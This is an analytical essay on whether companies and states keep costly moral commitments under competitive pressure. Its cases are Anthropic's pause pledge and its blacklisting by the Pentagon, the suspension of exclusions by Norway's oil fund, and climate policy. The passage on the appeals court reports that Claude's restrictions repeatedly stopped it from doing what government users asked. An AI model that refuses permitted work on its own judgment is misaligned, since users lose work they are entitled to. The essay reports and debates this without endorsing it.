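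A pause could have been very costly. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026. If two companies had equal revenue and one stopped growing while the other kept growing at that rate, the first company's share of their combined revenue would fall from 50% to 41% after three months and to 18% after a year. Rivals that cared less about safety would then be building the most capable models, and the risk to the public might not fall at all.

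This is a serious argument, but it can justify abandoning almost any commitment, and every company in the race can make it about its competitors. The old policy had also made restraint less of a competitive disadvantage. As Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies, and laws in California and New York then took up the idea. These laws bind several competitors at once, but they do not make anyone pause. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's later share prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Banks' climate alliances ran into a similar problem, which a later section describes.

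### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use. Its terms prohibited using Claude, its model, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). For a time, Claude was the only model the government allowed on classified work.

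Urwin (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* that Anthropic objected because it thought current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and that mass surveillance of Americans would violate their basic rights. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose without asking a supplier's permission. The dispute worsened after news broke that American forces had used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

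Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept them. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for firms from hostile countries, and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

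Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to lift their restrictions for government users on unclassified systems, Urwin reports. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal for classified work too. It said its models could not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that it would enforce this by running them only on its own cloud, with its safety systems and staff involved. Critics doubted that the contract prevented these uses, and Altman admitted OpenAI had rushed it. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a petition asking their companies to take Anthropic's position.

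If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Critics dispute that account, and if they are right, Anthropic's refusal mainly moved the work to a less demanding supplier.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, she noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

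The company lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, explains that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a model might fail during an operation. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions about regulating AI.

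Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her point matters beyond this contract, because a supplier that openly refuses a job is very different from one that secretly sabotages it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases. For now, the military cannot use Claude, and its contractors cannot use it on Pentagon work. Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's business, unless a court overturns it on appeal.

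### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It also warns in its share prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and could make customers delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

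Anthropic's revenue still rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so the $200 million contract was worth little more than a day's revenue. By late May investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, ahead of OpenAI's $852 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

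Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute. If the dispute cost it $3 billion in revenue, for example, its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would otherwise have been about 9% higher. At its third-quarter growth rate, it could make up that difference in about three weeks. Growth slowed that quarter, but Mowshowitz mostly blames stronger competition from OpenAI and customers' complaints about Anthropic's models.

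Some people rewarded the refusal. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States shortly after news of the designation. In April Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Businesses may have chosen Claude because it was good at writing code, so this is weak evidence that the refusal helped Anthropic commercially. Keeping staff may matter more than winning customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that employees who joined because of its safety mission could leave if they thought it was not living up to its values, so giving in to Hegseth would also have risked losing staff.

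But Anthropic was in more danger than its revenue suggests. Nearly half of that revenue comes through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all work for the military. If Hegseth's order to contractors had taken full effect, those three companies might have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Judge Lin prevented this, having suspended the designation and Trump's ban earlier in the case (Huamani 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*). Anthropic's survival may therefore reflect the protection of American courts as much as the market's tolerance for companies that act on principle.

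In Anthropic's position, a small drone software company that earned 90% of its revenue from the Pentagon could have gone bankrupt before any judge ruled. Founders of such companies will have noticed what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic told the appeals court that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, similarly warns of greater uncertainty for contractors. Companies that fear the consequences and so never adopt restrictions like Anthropic's will not appear in any count of failed firms.

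### Whether selection would continue after AGI

AGI could make selection much faster at first, because small differences in how much companies reinvest matter more when capital doubles every year. It could also weaken one incentive to keep moral commitments, the risk that employees will leave, because a company whose AI systems do nearly all the work would lose little if its human staff resigned.

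Selection between institutions would slow down or stop if the leading ones became secure. Suppose ten institutions divide all reachable resources equally, and none can take anything from the others. One that spends half its income on hospitals would still own a tenth of everything a thousand years later, but so would one with no moral commitments. Whether the ten had such commitments would therefore depend largely on what they had to do to become secure. If they had dropped every costly commitment along the way, they would keep their position, and security alone would not restore those commitments.

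Competition could also continue inside each institution, where managers or AI systems that gained more resources might gradually replace those that gained fewer. It could continue in space too, where the institutions that spent most on expansion might claim the most territory. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, that altruists could expand as fast as anyone else and spend most of their resources on doing good later.

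A company that doubles in size every year could give away about a thousand times as much if it waited ten years. But patients who need medicine now would die in the meantime, and the company's next leaders might keep the money. Some commitments cannot be postponed. Anthropic could have put off a donation until it was secure, but if it had allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance in 2026, it could not have undone that surveillance later.

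## How Norway's wealth fund has applied and suspended its ethical rules

Norway is the closest existing example of a rich, secure democracy that holds a vast surplus under written ethical rules. Its Government Pension Fund Global, or Oil Fund, invests the state's oil and gas revenue in foreign shares, bonds and property. European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* (2026) puts the fund at 21,300 billion kroner, a little over $2 trillion. That is about 3.8 million kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The fund has had ethical rules since 2004, but in November 2025 parliament suspended the power to exclude companies that break them.

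### The rules and who applied them

The rules come from a committee chaired by the law professor Hans Petter Graver, which reported in 2003. The committee thought the fund was ethically obliged to earn a good return, so that future generations would share in the oil wealth, and to avoid investments with an unacceptable risk of making it complicit in serious wrongs. It did not ask the fund to improve the world. In 2021 parliament unanimously affirmed that the two aims were equally important, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025).

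Some companies break the fund's rules by making certain products, such as nuclear weapons, cluster munitions, tobacco or recreational cannabis. Mining and power companies break them if they get at least 30% of their income from coal for power stations, or if they mine or burn more than a fixed amount of it. Other companies break them if there is an unacceptable risk that their conduct contributes to wrongs such as serious human rights violations, abuses in war, severe environmental damage or gross corruption. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep all these criteria but change what happens to a company that meets them.

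Before the suspension, parliament approved the framework and the finance ministry wrote the guidelines. An independent five-member Council on Ethics investigated companies and published its recommendations. The board of Norges Bank, the central bank, then decided whether to exclude a company, place it under observation or try to influence it as a shareholder. The bank dealt with coal companies without the Council. This arrangement made it hard for a minister to protect a favoured company and let ministers tell an angry foreign government that they had not made the decision.

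According to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the Council assessed more than 1,000 cases in that period, and Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on its recommendation. The hardest question was often whether a company had contributed to someone else's wrongdoing. In cases about war, the Council considered how much the company's activities had helped make the wrongdoing possible and whether it supplied products specially adapted for the conflict. Companies linked to Myanmar, the West Bank, Sudan and Ukraine accounted for almost a quarter of the decisions to exclude companies or place them under observation.

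### What the exclusions cost

The fund's managers try to match or beat the return of a benchmark list of shares. They measure the cost of exclusions by comparing the benchmark's return with what it would have been if the excluded companies were still on the list. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment*, the managers' report for 2025, finds that product exclusions have lowered the benchmark's return by about 0.04 percentage points a year since 2006, mainly because weapons manufacturers did well. Conduct exclusions have raised it by about 0.01 points a year.

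Shares made up 71.3% of the fund at the end of 2025, according to Sharecast News (2026). The fund therefore holds about 15,190 billion kroner of shares (21,300 billion × 0.713), and the yearly effect at its present size is:

| Exclusions | Effect on annual return | Calculation | Kroner a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | −0.04 points | 15,190 billion × 0.0004 | 6.1 billion lost |
| Conduct | +0.01 points | 15,190 billion × 0.0001 | 1.5 billion gained |
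| Both | −0.03 points | 15,190 billion × 0.0003 | 4.6 billion lost |

The net cost of 4.6 billion kroner is about 800 kroner per Norwegian. Because the managers round to two decimal places, the true total could be about 0.8 billion higher or lower. The fund earned 2,360 billion kroner in 2025, an average of 4.6 billion about every 17 hours.

Most Norwegians would probably accept this. Norsk Folkehjelp's *Til hvilken pris* cites a poll in which 73% wanted the fund to earn a little less if that helped avoid human rights violations. Norsk Folkehjelp is an aid organisation that campaigns for stricter rules, and it is easy to agree to "a little less", but Norway has given up roughly that much.

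### Whether exclusion changes companies

Exclusion seems to have had little effect on the companies. *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2025) found that shares in excluded companies earned about 5% a year more than standard models of risk would predict. This could be because many investors avoid such companies, which then have to offer higher returns to attract money. But the fund does not seem to have caused the difference. It owned 1.5% of a company on average, and when it sold its stake or announced an exclusion, the share price dipped only briefly.

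The 5% figure does not necessarily conflict with the managers' finding that conduct exclusions raised returns. Of the 189 companies in the study, 123 were excluded over coal, weapons or tobacco rather than conduct, and the study adjusts for risk, unlike a simple comparison of benchmarks.

Only 14% of the companies changed enough for the fund to lift the exclusion. According to a poster about the study by Berle and colleagues, eleven companies changed what they produced, seven stopped the activity and four sold the subsidiary responsible, though those subsidiaries may have carried on as before under new owners. The 14% does not include companies that behaved better because they feared exclusion, and these would be very hard to count.

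The fund can meet the Graver Committee's second obligation without changing anybody's behaviour. If it sells its shares in a company responsible for abuse to another investor at the same price, Norway no longer profits from the abuse, but the victims are no better off. A leader who cared mainly about results would therefore see little value in most of the exclusions.

### From Gaza to the suspension

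In August 2025, during an election campaign, the newspaper Aftenposten revealed that the fund had invested in a company that maintained warplanes used in Gaza. Wergeland and Lydersen (2026), in *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*, recount that the leader of the Socialist Left party then refused to negotiate a budget with the governing Labour Party until the fund had sold its shares in several companies. On 25 August the fund announced it was pulling out of five Israeli companies and Caterpillar, the American manufacturer whose bulldozers had demolished homes in Gaza. The Council had recommended excluding Caterpillar, but the campaign made the issue urgent, and electoral pressure at this point was pushing Norway to apply its rules more strictly.

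The US State Department then protested, and Senator Lindsey Graham suggested tariffs on countries that shunned American companies and visa bans for those who ran such funds. More than half of the fund's investments are in the United States, according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*. Norway also borders Russia and relies on American protection. This pressure was a form of security competition in which the threat came from an ally, and it made Norway cautious despite its wealth.

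The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, announced a review of the rules in October. He warned that they could force the fund to sell the world's largest technology companies, some of which supply cloud computing to Israel. Selling computing to an army might count as contributing to its abuses if selling it bulldozers could. The fund invests in more than 7,000 companies so that its returns follow the world's stock markets, and it cannot do this well without the largest ones. *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet* (2026), by the Norwegian trade union confederation LO, also identifies the risk of forced sales as a central reason for the review.

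Suppose that companies making up 20% of the benchmark earn two percentage points a year more than the rest. Excluding them would lower the fund's return by 0.4 points, or about 61 billion kroner a year, which is 13 times the net cost of all the existing exclusions. If they earned two points less than the rest, excluding them would raise the return by the same amount, so exclusion would mainly make the return much riskier. After AGI, a few companies might own most of the world's productive capacity, and a fund that refused to invest in them would have little left to buy.

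Norway also depends more on the fund as the fund grows. The government estimates that the fund will pay for about 27% of the central government's budget in 2026. Norway's guideline is to spend about 3% of the fund a year, so losing a tenth of the fund's value would eventually cut annual spending by 64 billion kroner. Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, asks whether Norway can still afford its ethics now that the welfare state relies on the world's stock markets. Because Norway has built its public services around the fund's returns, getting richer may not make it worry less about money.

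On 4 November 2025 parliament voted to suspend the Council's power to recommend exclusions. Labour had presented the proposal that day, without the usual committee stage or a public hearing, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* by the anti-nuclear campaign ICAN Norge. *Innspill til utvalget etisk rammeverk SPU* (2026), a submission to the review, notes that parliament had decided five months earlier that the ethics work should follow UN and OECD standards.

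Under the interim rules, which took effect on 7 November, the Council privately tells the bank about companies that meet the criteria. The bank can talk to them or vote its shares. It may lift old exclusions but not impose new ones. When the rules changed, the bank was still carrying out decisions to exclude five more companies. Council member Cecilie Hellestveit resigned. According to LO, a UN working group on business and human rights concluded in March 2026 that removing the option to exclude companies was incompatible with UN principles.

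The managers can still sell shares in a company if they think its conduct will reduce its value. They made 58 such decisions in 2025, 19 of them over human rights risks, and have made 633 since 2012. They can therefore do what an ethical rule would require as long as they have a financial reason, like an American board that describes a charitable gift as good for business.

Elected politicians changed the fund's mandate to suspend the rules because they feared retaliation and lower returns. Inertia was not the cause, since the bank and the Council had been carrying out the rules. Neither was trustee law, since the state owns the fund and can decide what its managers may consider. The written rules had constrained the managers for two decades, but they did little to bind a parliament that could suspend them in a day.

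### What the review committee proposed

A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, delivered its report, NOU 2026:11, on 15 October 2026. The Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), where one member teaches, summarises it in *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The committee would keep the two obligations, but the fund should now "seek to avoid" companies with an unacceptable risk of contributing to serious wrongs. According to Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026), economic considerations could also override ethical ones.

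If the Council identified such a company, the bank would normally try to influence it first, and could exclude it if that failed. The Council would still assess the risk but would no longer recommend what to do. Under the old rules the bank could already disagree with the Council, and it placed seven companies under observation that the Council had wanted to exclude. But the Council published its recommendations, so these disagreements were public. The committee still wants exclusions and the reasons for them to be public, but this would not reveal cases where the Council would have preferred exclusion and the bank chose to keep talking to the company.

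The fund's record gives some support for engagement. Of 59 companies that the managers pressed to adopt net-zero emissions targets, 17%, or about ten, adopted targets based on climate science. That was a higher share than among similar companies the managers had not approached. The managers were judging their own work, though, and setting a target is easier than cutting emissions. Engagement can also take a long time. In 2013 the ministry asked the bank to press Shell and Eni over oil pollution in the Niger Delta. The talks with Shell ended in 2025, after the company had sold its onshore business in Nigeria.

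Agency loss is also a risk. Parliament says it wants to avoid complicity, but a bank whose main task is to earn money would choose how to respond. Although the bank's staff may know more about the companies than the Council does, they would have a reason to keep talking to a profitable one.

The most controversial proposal would let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, but only in countries that are allied with Norway and recognised as nuclear powers by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, namely the United States, Britain and France. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that Stoltenberg called it "a paradox" that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons but its fund cannot invest in the companies behind them. This is reason of state in a modest form, because whether making a nuclear weapon is acceptable would depend partly on whether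 the country is an ally. Supporters could reply that the old rule let Norway benefit from the weapons while pretending to have nothing to do with them.

The Greens called the proposal completely crazy, and the Socialist Left and some Labour politicians also opposed it. The Red Cross called it a deadly signal, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). The Conservatives thought the report was a good starting point, and only the right-wing Progress Party clearly welcomed the nuclear exception. Labour could pass the exception with votes from the right, but it needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, which gives those two parties strong bargaining power. The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the government would consult on the report before making its own proposal. Stoltenberg has told the unions that the framework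 from 2027 will follow UN and OECD standards, according to LO's *Responsible asset management* (2026).

### Why the fund avoids complicity but does not fight poverty

Norway could also have asked the fund to help the world's poorest people. Between January and May 2025, a citizens' assembly of 56 people from across the country discussed how Norway should use its wealth for the world, for Norwegians and for future generations. Seven civil society organisations, including Save the Children and WWF, set up the assembly, according to *The Citizens Assembly for Norways future recommendation report*. Reuters reports that the assembly wanted to set aside a fixed percentage of the fund for sustainable investments in developing countries, accepting higher risk and lower returns.

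The request was modest because the fund would still own the investments. If the fund set aside 1% of its value, or 213 billion kroner, and earned three percentage points less on that money, the cost would be about 6.4 billion kroner a year. The existing exclusions cost 4.6 billion, so cost alone does not explain why Norway adopted one policy and not the other.

A duty to avoid complicity has a limit, while a duty to reduce poverty could absorb the whole fund. Once the fund has sold its shares in every company that makes cluster munitions, it has met that duty for those weapons unless another company starts making them. People with different moral views can also more easily agree that Norway should not profit from forced labour than agree on how much it owes to poor foreigners.

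A second difference is who benefits from the money. Excluding a company moves Norwegians' savings to other companies, whereas investing for lower returns deliberately gives up some of those savings to help outsiders. The trustee argument is therefore much stronger against the assembly's proposal than against the exclusions.

Norwegian officials also want to protect the fund from competing claims. If 1% could go to developing countries, politicians might ask for another 1% for Norwegian hospitals or railways. Ekspertrådet for SPU (2026), a council of experts on the fund, says parliament should meet such aims through the ordinary budget. This is a sensible reason to keep the fund's managers out of development policy. Norway does give around 1% of its national income in aid, about four times the average for the main donor countries.

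But parliament could double Norway's aid without changing the fund's mandate. The mandate is why the fund's managers do not fight poverty, but how much aid a country with 3.8 million kroner in savings per person gives depends on what its voters and politicians want. Aid has to compete with Norwegian schools and pensions every year, whereas the exclusions stayed in place without anyone having to vote for them again.

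### Abandoned principle or a fair balance

Critics can say that Norway kept its principles only until they threatened to become expensive. Parliament suspended the exclusions ten weeks after the decision on Caterpillar, before the fund had sold its shares in any technology giant. Nobody had shown that the Council was wrong about complicity. Under the interim rules, the bank can readmit companies but cannot exclude them. The proposed nuclear exception would also relax the weapons rule, which has cost the fund more than any other part of the framework.

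Defenders can reply that the framework always contained two duties, and that the Graver Committee could not have foreseen a market dominated by so few companies. Losing 61 billion kroner a year would hurt patients and pensioners, including some not yet born. An elected parliament made the decision openly, left the old exclusions in place and asked a committee to propose new rules within a year. That committee would keep exclusion as an option.

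This defence works better for the review than for the suspension. If the worry was about a handful of giant companies, parliament could have paused only the largest cases. It also stopped the fund from excluding a small plantation company that used forced labour, even though excluding it would have cost almost nothing. Norway would have found an exemption for giant companies alone embarrassing to defend, but it would have had to admit what it was doing.

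A government that is really balancing two duties should be able to say roughly how much return it would give up to avoid complicity. Norway could accept a cost of up to 0.1 percentage points a year on the fund's shares, or about 15 billion kroner. That is more than three times the present cost and would allow many more exclusions. The limit might still be too low to exclude the largest technology companies. Norwegians would then know that they were keeping those shares, and profiting from conduct their own rules condemned, because selling them would cost too much.

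## Climate policy as a test of institutions that accept a conclusion

Norway's ethical rules bind only one fund, whereas nearly every government has accepted a moral conclusion about climate change. Governments accepted it long enough ago that what they have done since is a fair test of whether institutions act on the moral conclusions they accept.

### What governments and the public agreed to

In 1992 governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, whose preamble describes them as "determined to protect the climate system for present and future generations" (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). In the Paris Agreement of 2015 they agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Most large emitters later set a date for reaching net zero, when they will remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit. The EU and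 Britain chose 2050, China 2060 and India 2070. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

The conclusion that governments should limit climate change was a moral one because many of the people who would benefit are poor foreigners or not yet born. But governments also expected to protect their own citizens, so climate policy is an easier test than asking them to give money away.

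The public seems to agree with the treaties. In 2021 and 2022 the economist Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 89% wanted their government to do more and 69% would give 1% of their income to fight global warming (Evans, *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*, 2024). But on average people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would give, according to Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024).

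Saying you would give money is easier than giving it, and in Britain and the United States only 48% said they would. Andre and colleagues accept that support for a particular tax would depend on its details. Still, a president who, like the public, underestimates how many people are willing to give will overestimate how many votes a climate policy would lose her. The same mistake may also reduce what people actually give, because they tend to contribute more when they think others will.

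### How far action has fallen short

The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to an October 2026 report by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) described in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion, according to UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP no longer thinks the world can keep warming to 1.5°C, and now asks what would limit the peak to 1.7–1.8°C and bring temperatures back down by 2100.

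| Cut in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| What countries have pledged | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| What would probably keep warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| What would give an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Jendrischik (2026), in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, puts the chance of exceeding that at one in three and the chance of exceeding 3.4°C at one in ten. The projection falls to 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges for 2035, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). It falls to 2.1°C if they also reach net zero on time, according to Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report.

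Governments have promised almost enough climate action for the second half of the century, when other people will be in office. Their promises for the next ten years are much weaker, and their current policies are weaker still.

### Why each country waits for the others

One explanation is free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. Suppose ten identical countries can each spend $100 billion on cutting emissions. Each country's cuts prevent $300 billion of damage, spread evenly among the ten, so each of them gains $30 billion.

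| | The other nine cut | The other nine do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| This country cuts | Gains $200 billion | Loses $70 billion |
| This country does nothing | Gains $270 billion | Gains nothing |

Each of the ten countries is $70 billion better off doing nothing, whatever the others do. If all ten consider only their own interests, each misses out on $200 billion.

A government that cared enough about foreigners would cut anyway. Let w be the value it places on a dollar of benefit abroad, compared with a dollar at home. It should act alone if

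30 + 270w > 100

which is true when w is above about 0.26. So free-riding stops only governments that value foreigners at about a quarter of their own citizens or less. A government that really meant to protect "present and future generations" everywhere would not need to wait. And if the cost of the cuts fell from $100 billion to $25 billion, even a completely selfish government would make them.

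Governments sometimes wait for each other to act. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that did not also bind developing countries. Voters may feel the same way. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2022) describes experiments in several countries in which people supported costly climate policies more when other countries took part.

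In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger found little evidence that governments' climate policies depend on what other countries do, as the free-riding explanation predicts. They think domestic fights over who pays explain more. Fossil fuel subsidies support their view, because free-riding can explain why a country won't pay to cut its emissions but not why it pays to increase them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that governments spent $1.3 trillion in 2022 on keeping fossil fuels cheaper than they cost to supply.

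The rules of the UN talks make agreement harder because decisions need consensus, so any government can block them. At COP31, the annual conference, held in Antalya in November 2026, a small group of countries blocked any wording on fossil fuels and a larger group refused to accept a text without it, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). The main agreement collapsed, which Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame on the EU's threat to walk out. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak promises of money. Around 80 countries did sign a voluntary pledge to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

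### Who pays, and when

Even a single world government would have to pay for emissions cuts well before they did much good. Five more years of emissions at the current rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. Britain produces less than 1% of the total, so even if a British government cut the country's emissions to zero for a whole five-year term, it would lower the peak by less than a thousandth of a degree, and voters would notice the bills much sooner than the benefit.

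How much a government should pay now to prevent climate damage depends partly on the discount rate, which is how much less it values a benefit for each year of delay. At 5% a year, preventing $100 of damage in 75 years is worth about $2.60 today. At 1.4%, the rate the economist Nicholas Stern used in a 2006 review for the British government, it is worth about $35. Governments that agree they owe something to future people can therefore disagree widely about how much.

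The costs also fall more heavily on some people than on others. If a policy takes $10 billion from 100,000 coal workers and mine owners and gives $20 billion to a billion other people, the losers will fight hard because they lose $100,000 each, while most of the winners will do nothing to support it because they gain only $20 each. Smaller losses can also stop a policy if they make many people angry enough. In December 2018, after weeks of protests by the *gilets jaunes*, the French government cancelled a fuel tax rise that would have added 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel.

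Isak Stoddard and colleagues (2021), in *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation*, reviewed research from nine fields to explain why annual carbon dioxide emissions had risen by about 60% since 1990. They concluded that the explanations had the role of power in common, including the influence of the fossil fuel industry and others who profit from the present system. Such a review cannot show how much of the rise these interests caused. Much of the rise occurred as China and India became less poor, and the 1992 UN climate convention explicitly accepted that developing countries would need more energy.

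### What Exxon, BP and the banks did

Exxon's scientists gave its leaders mostly accurate forecasts of global warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran et al., 2023) compared the forecasts that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with what later happened. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, and on average they predicted 0.2°C of warming per decade, close to what occurred. In public, the company stressed how uncertain the science was. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone.

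BP's leaders accepted the conclusion and acted on it for a while. In 2020 the company promised to produce 40% less oil and gas by 2030. It lowered the target to 25% in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up prices, and dropped it in February 2025. Its chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, said BP had gone "too far, too fast". The company then planned to spend about $10 billion a year on oil and gas, and cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year.

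The law did not force BP to change course. English judges leave such decisions to directors, as ClientEarth found when it tried to sue the directors of Shell. But BP's shares had done worse than its rivals', and Elliott, an investment firm known for forcing changes at companies, had bought almost 5% of BP, so the directors could still have lost their jobs. The original plan to cut BP's output by 40% would also have reduced the world's emissions by less than that figure suggests, because BP meant to sell some of its oilfields, and the buyers would presumably have kept pumping.

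The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was an attempt to get competitors to give something up together. It began in 2021 with 43 banks and grew to more than 140, which promised to align their lending with net zero by 2050. Republican officials in several American states investigated the members and suggested that a joint promise to lend less to oil companies could break competition law. The six largest American banks left in the weeks before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The remaining members weakened the rules that April, HSBC and Barclays left in the summer, and in October the rest voted to close the alliance.

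A bank that stayed would have turned away business that departing banks could take. Anthropic cited the same competitive pressure when it dropped its promise to pause. The banks also had to contend with competition law, which exists to stop companies from agreeing to restrict what they supply. Such an agreement can look much like a cartel even when it is made for moral reasons. A government could have solved both problems by requiring every bank to follow the same rule.

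### Norway's oil

Norway cannot cite poverty or shareholder pressure as a reason to keep producing oil. About 96% of the new cars Norwegians bought in 2025 were electric, but the country still pumps about 2% of the world's oil and keeps offering companies new areas to explore. The state takes 78% of oil profits in tax and owns most of the largest producer.

Norwegian ministers argue that Europe needs Norwegian gas because it no longer wants Russia's, and that other countries would replace any oil Norway left in the ground. The first argument has been strong since 2022. The second is only partly true, because cutting production raises the price, and people then burn less oil. Taran Fæhn and colleagues (2017) estimated that if Norway wanted to cut global emissions as cheaply as possible by its own actions, about two-thirds of the cut should come from producing less oil.

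Norway has $2 trillion in savings and could afford to produce less oil and gas. It still finds it hard to give up a profitable industry because its workers, coastal towns and budget all depend on the money.

### What has gone right

Climate policy has had mixed results. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections pointed to 3–3.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.8°C now. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since. UNEP gives the agreement some of the credit, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). But UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes some of the recent fall in the projections to a change of method. Rogelj adds that the best case got worse in the past year, mainly because the United States abandoned many of its policies.

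Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Electricity from a new solar plant cost almost 90% less in 2019 than in 2009. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, more than a third of the capacity of all its existing power stations, largely because households and factories were tired of expensive, unreliable grid electricity. They had reason to buy the panels whether or not they cared about the climate. This is equivalent to the price falling below $30 billion in the ten-country example.

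Moral agreement helped lower the price of solar panels, because a few countries with strong convictions paid for them while they were still expensive. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high payments to anyone who installed panels, and German households funded this through their electricity bills. Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply the large market the subsidy created, and their costs fell as they produced more, which made panels cheap for the whole world.

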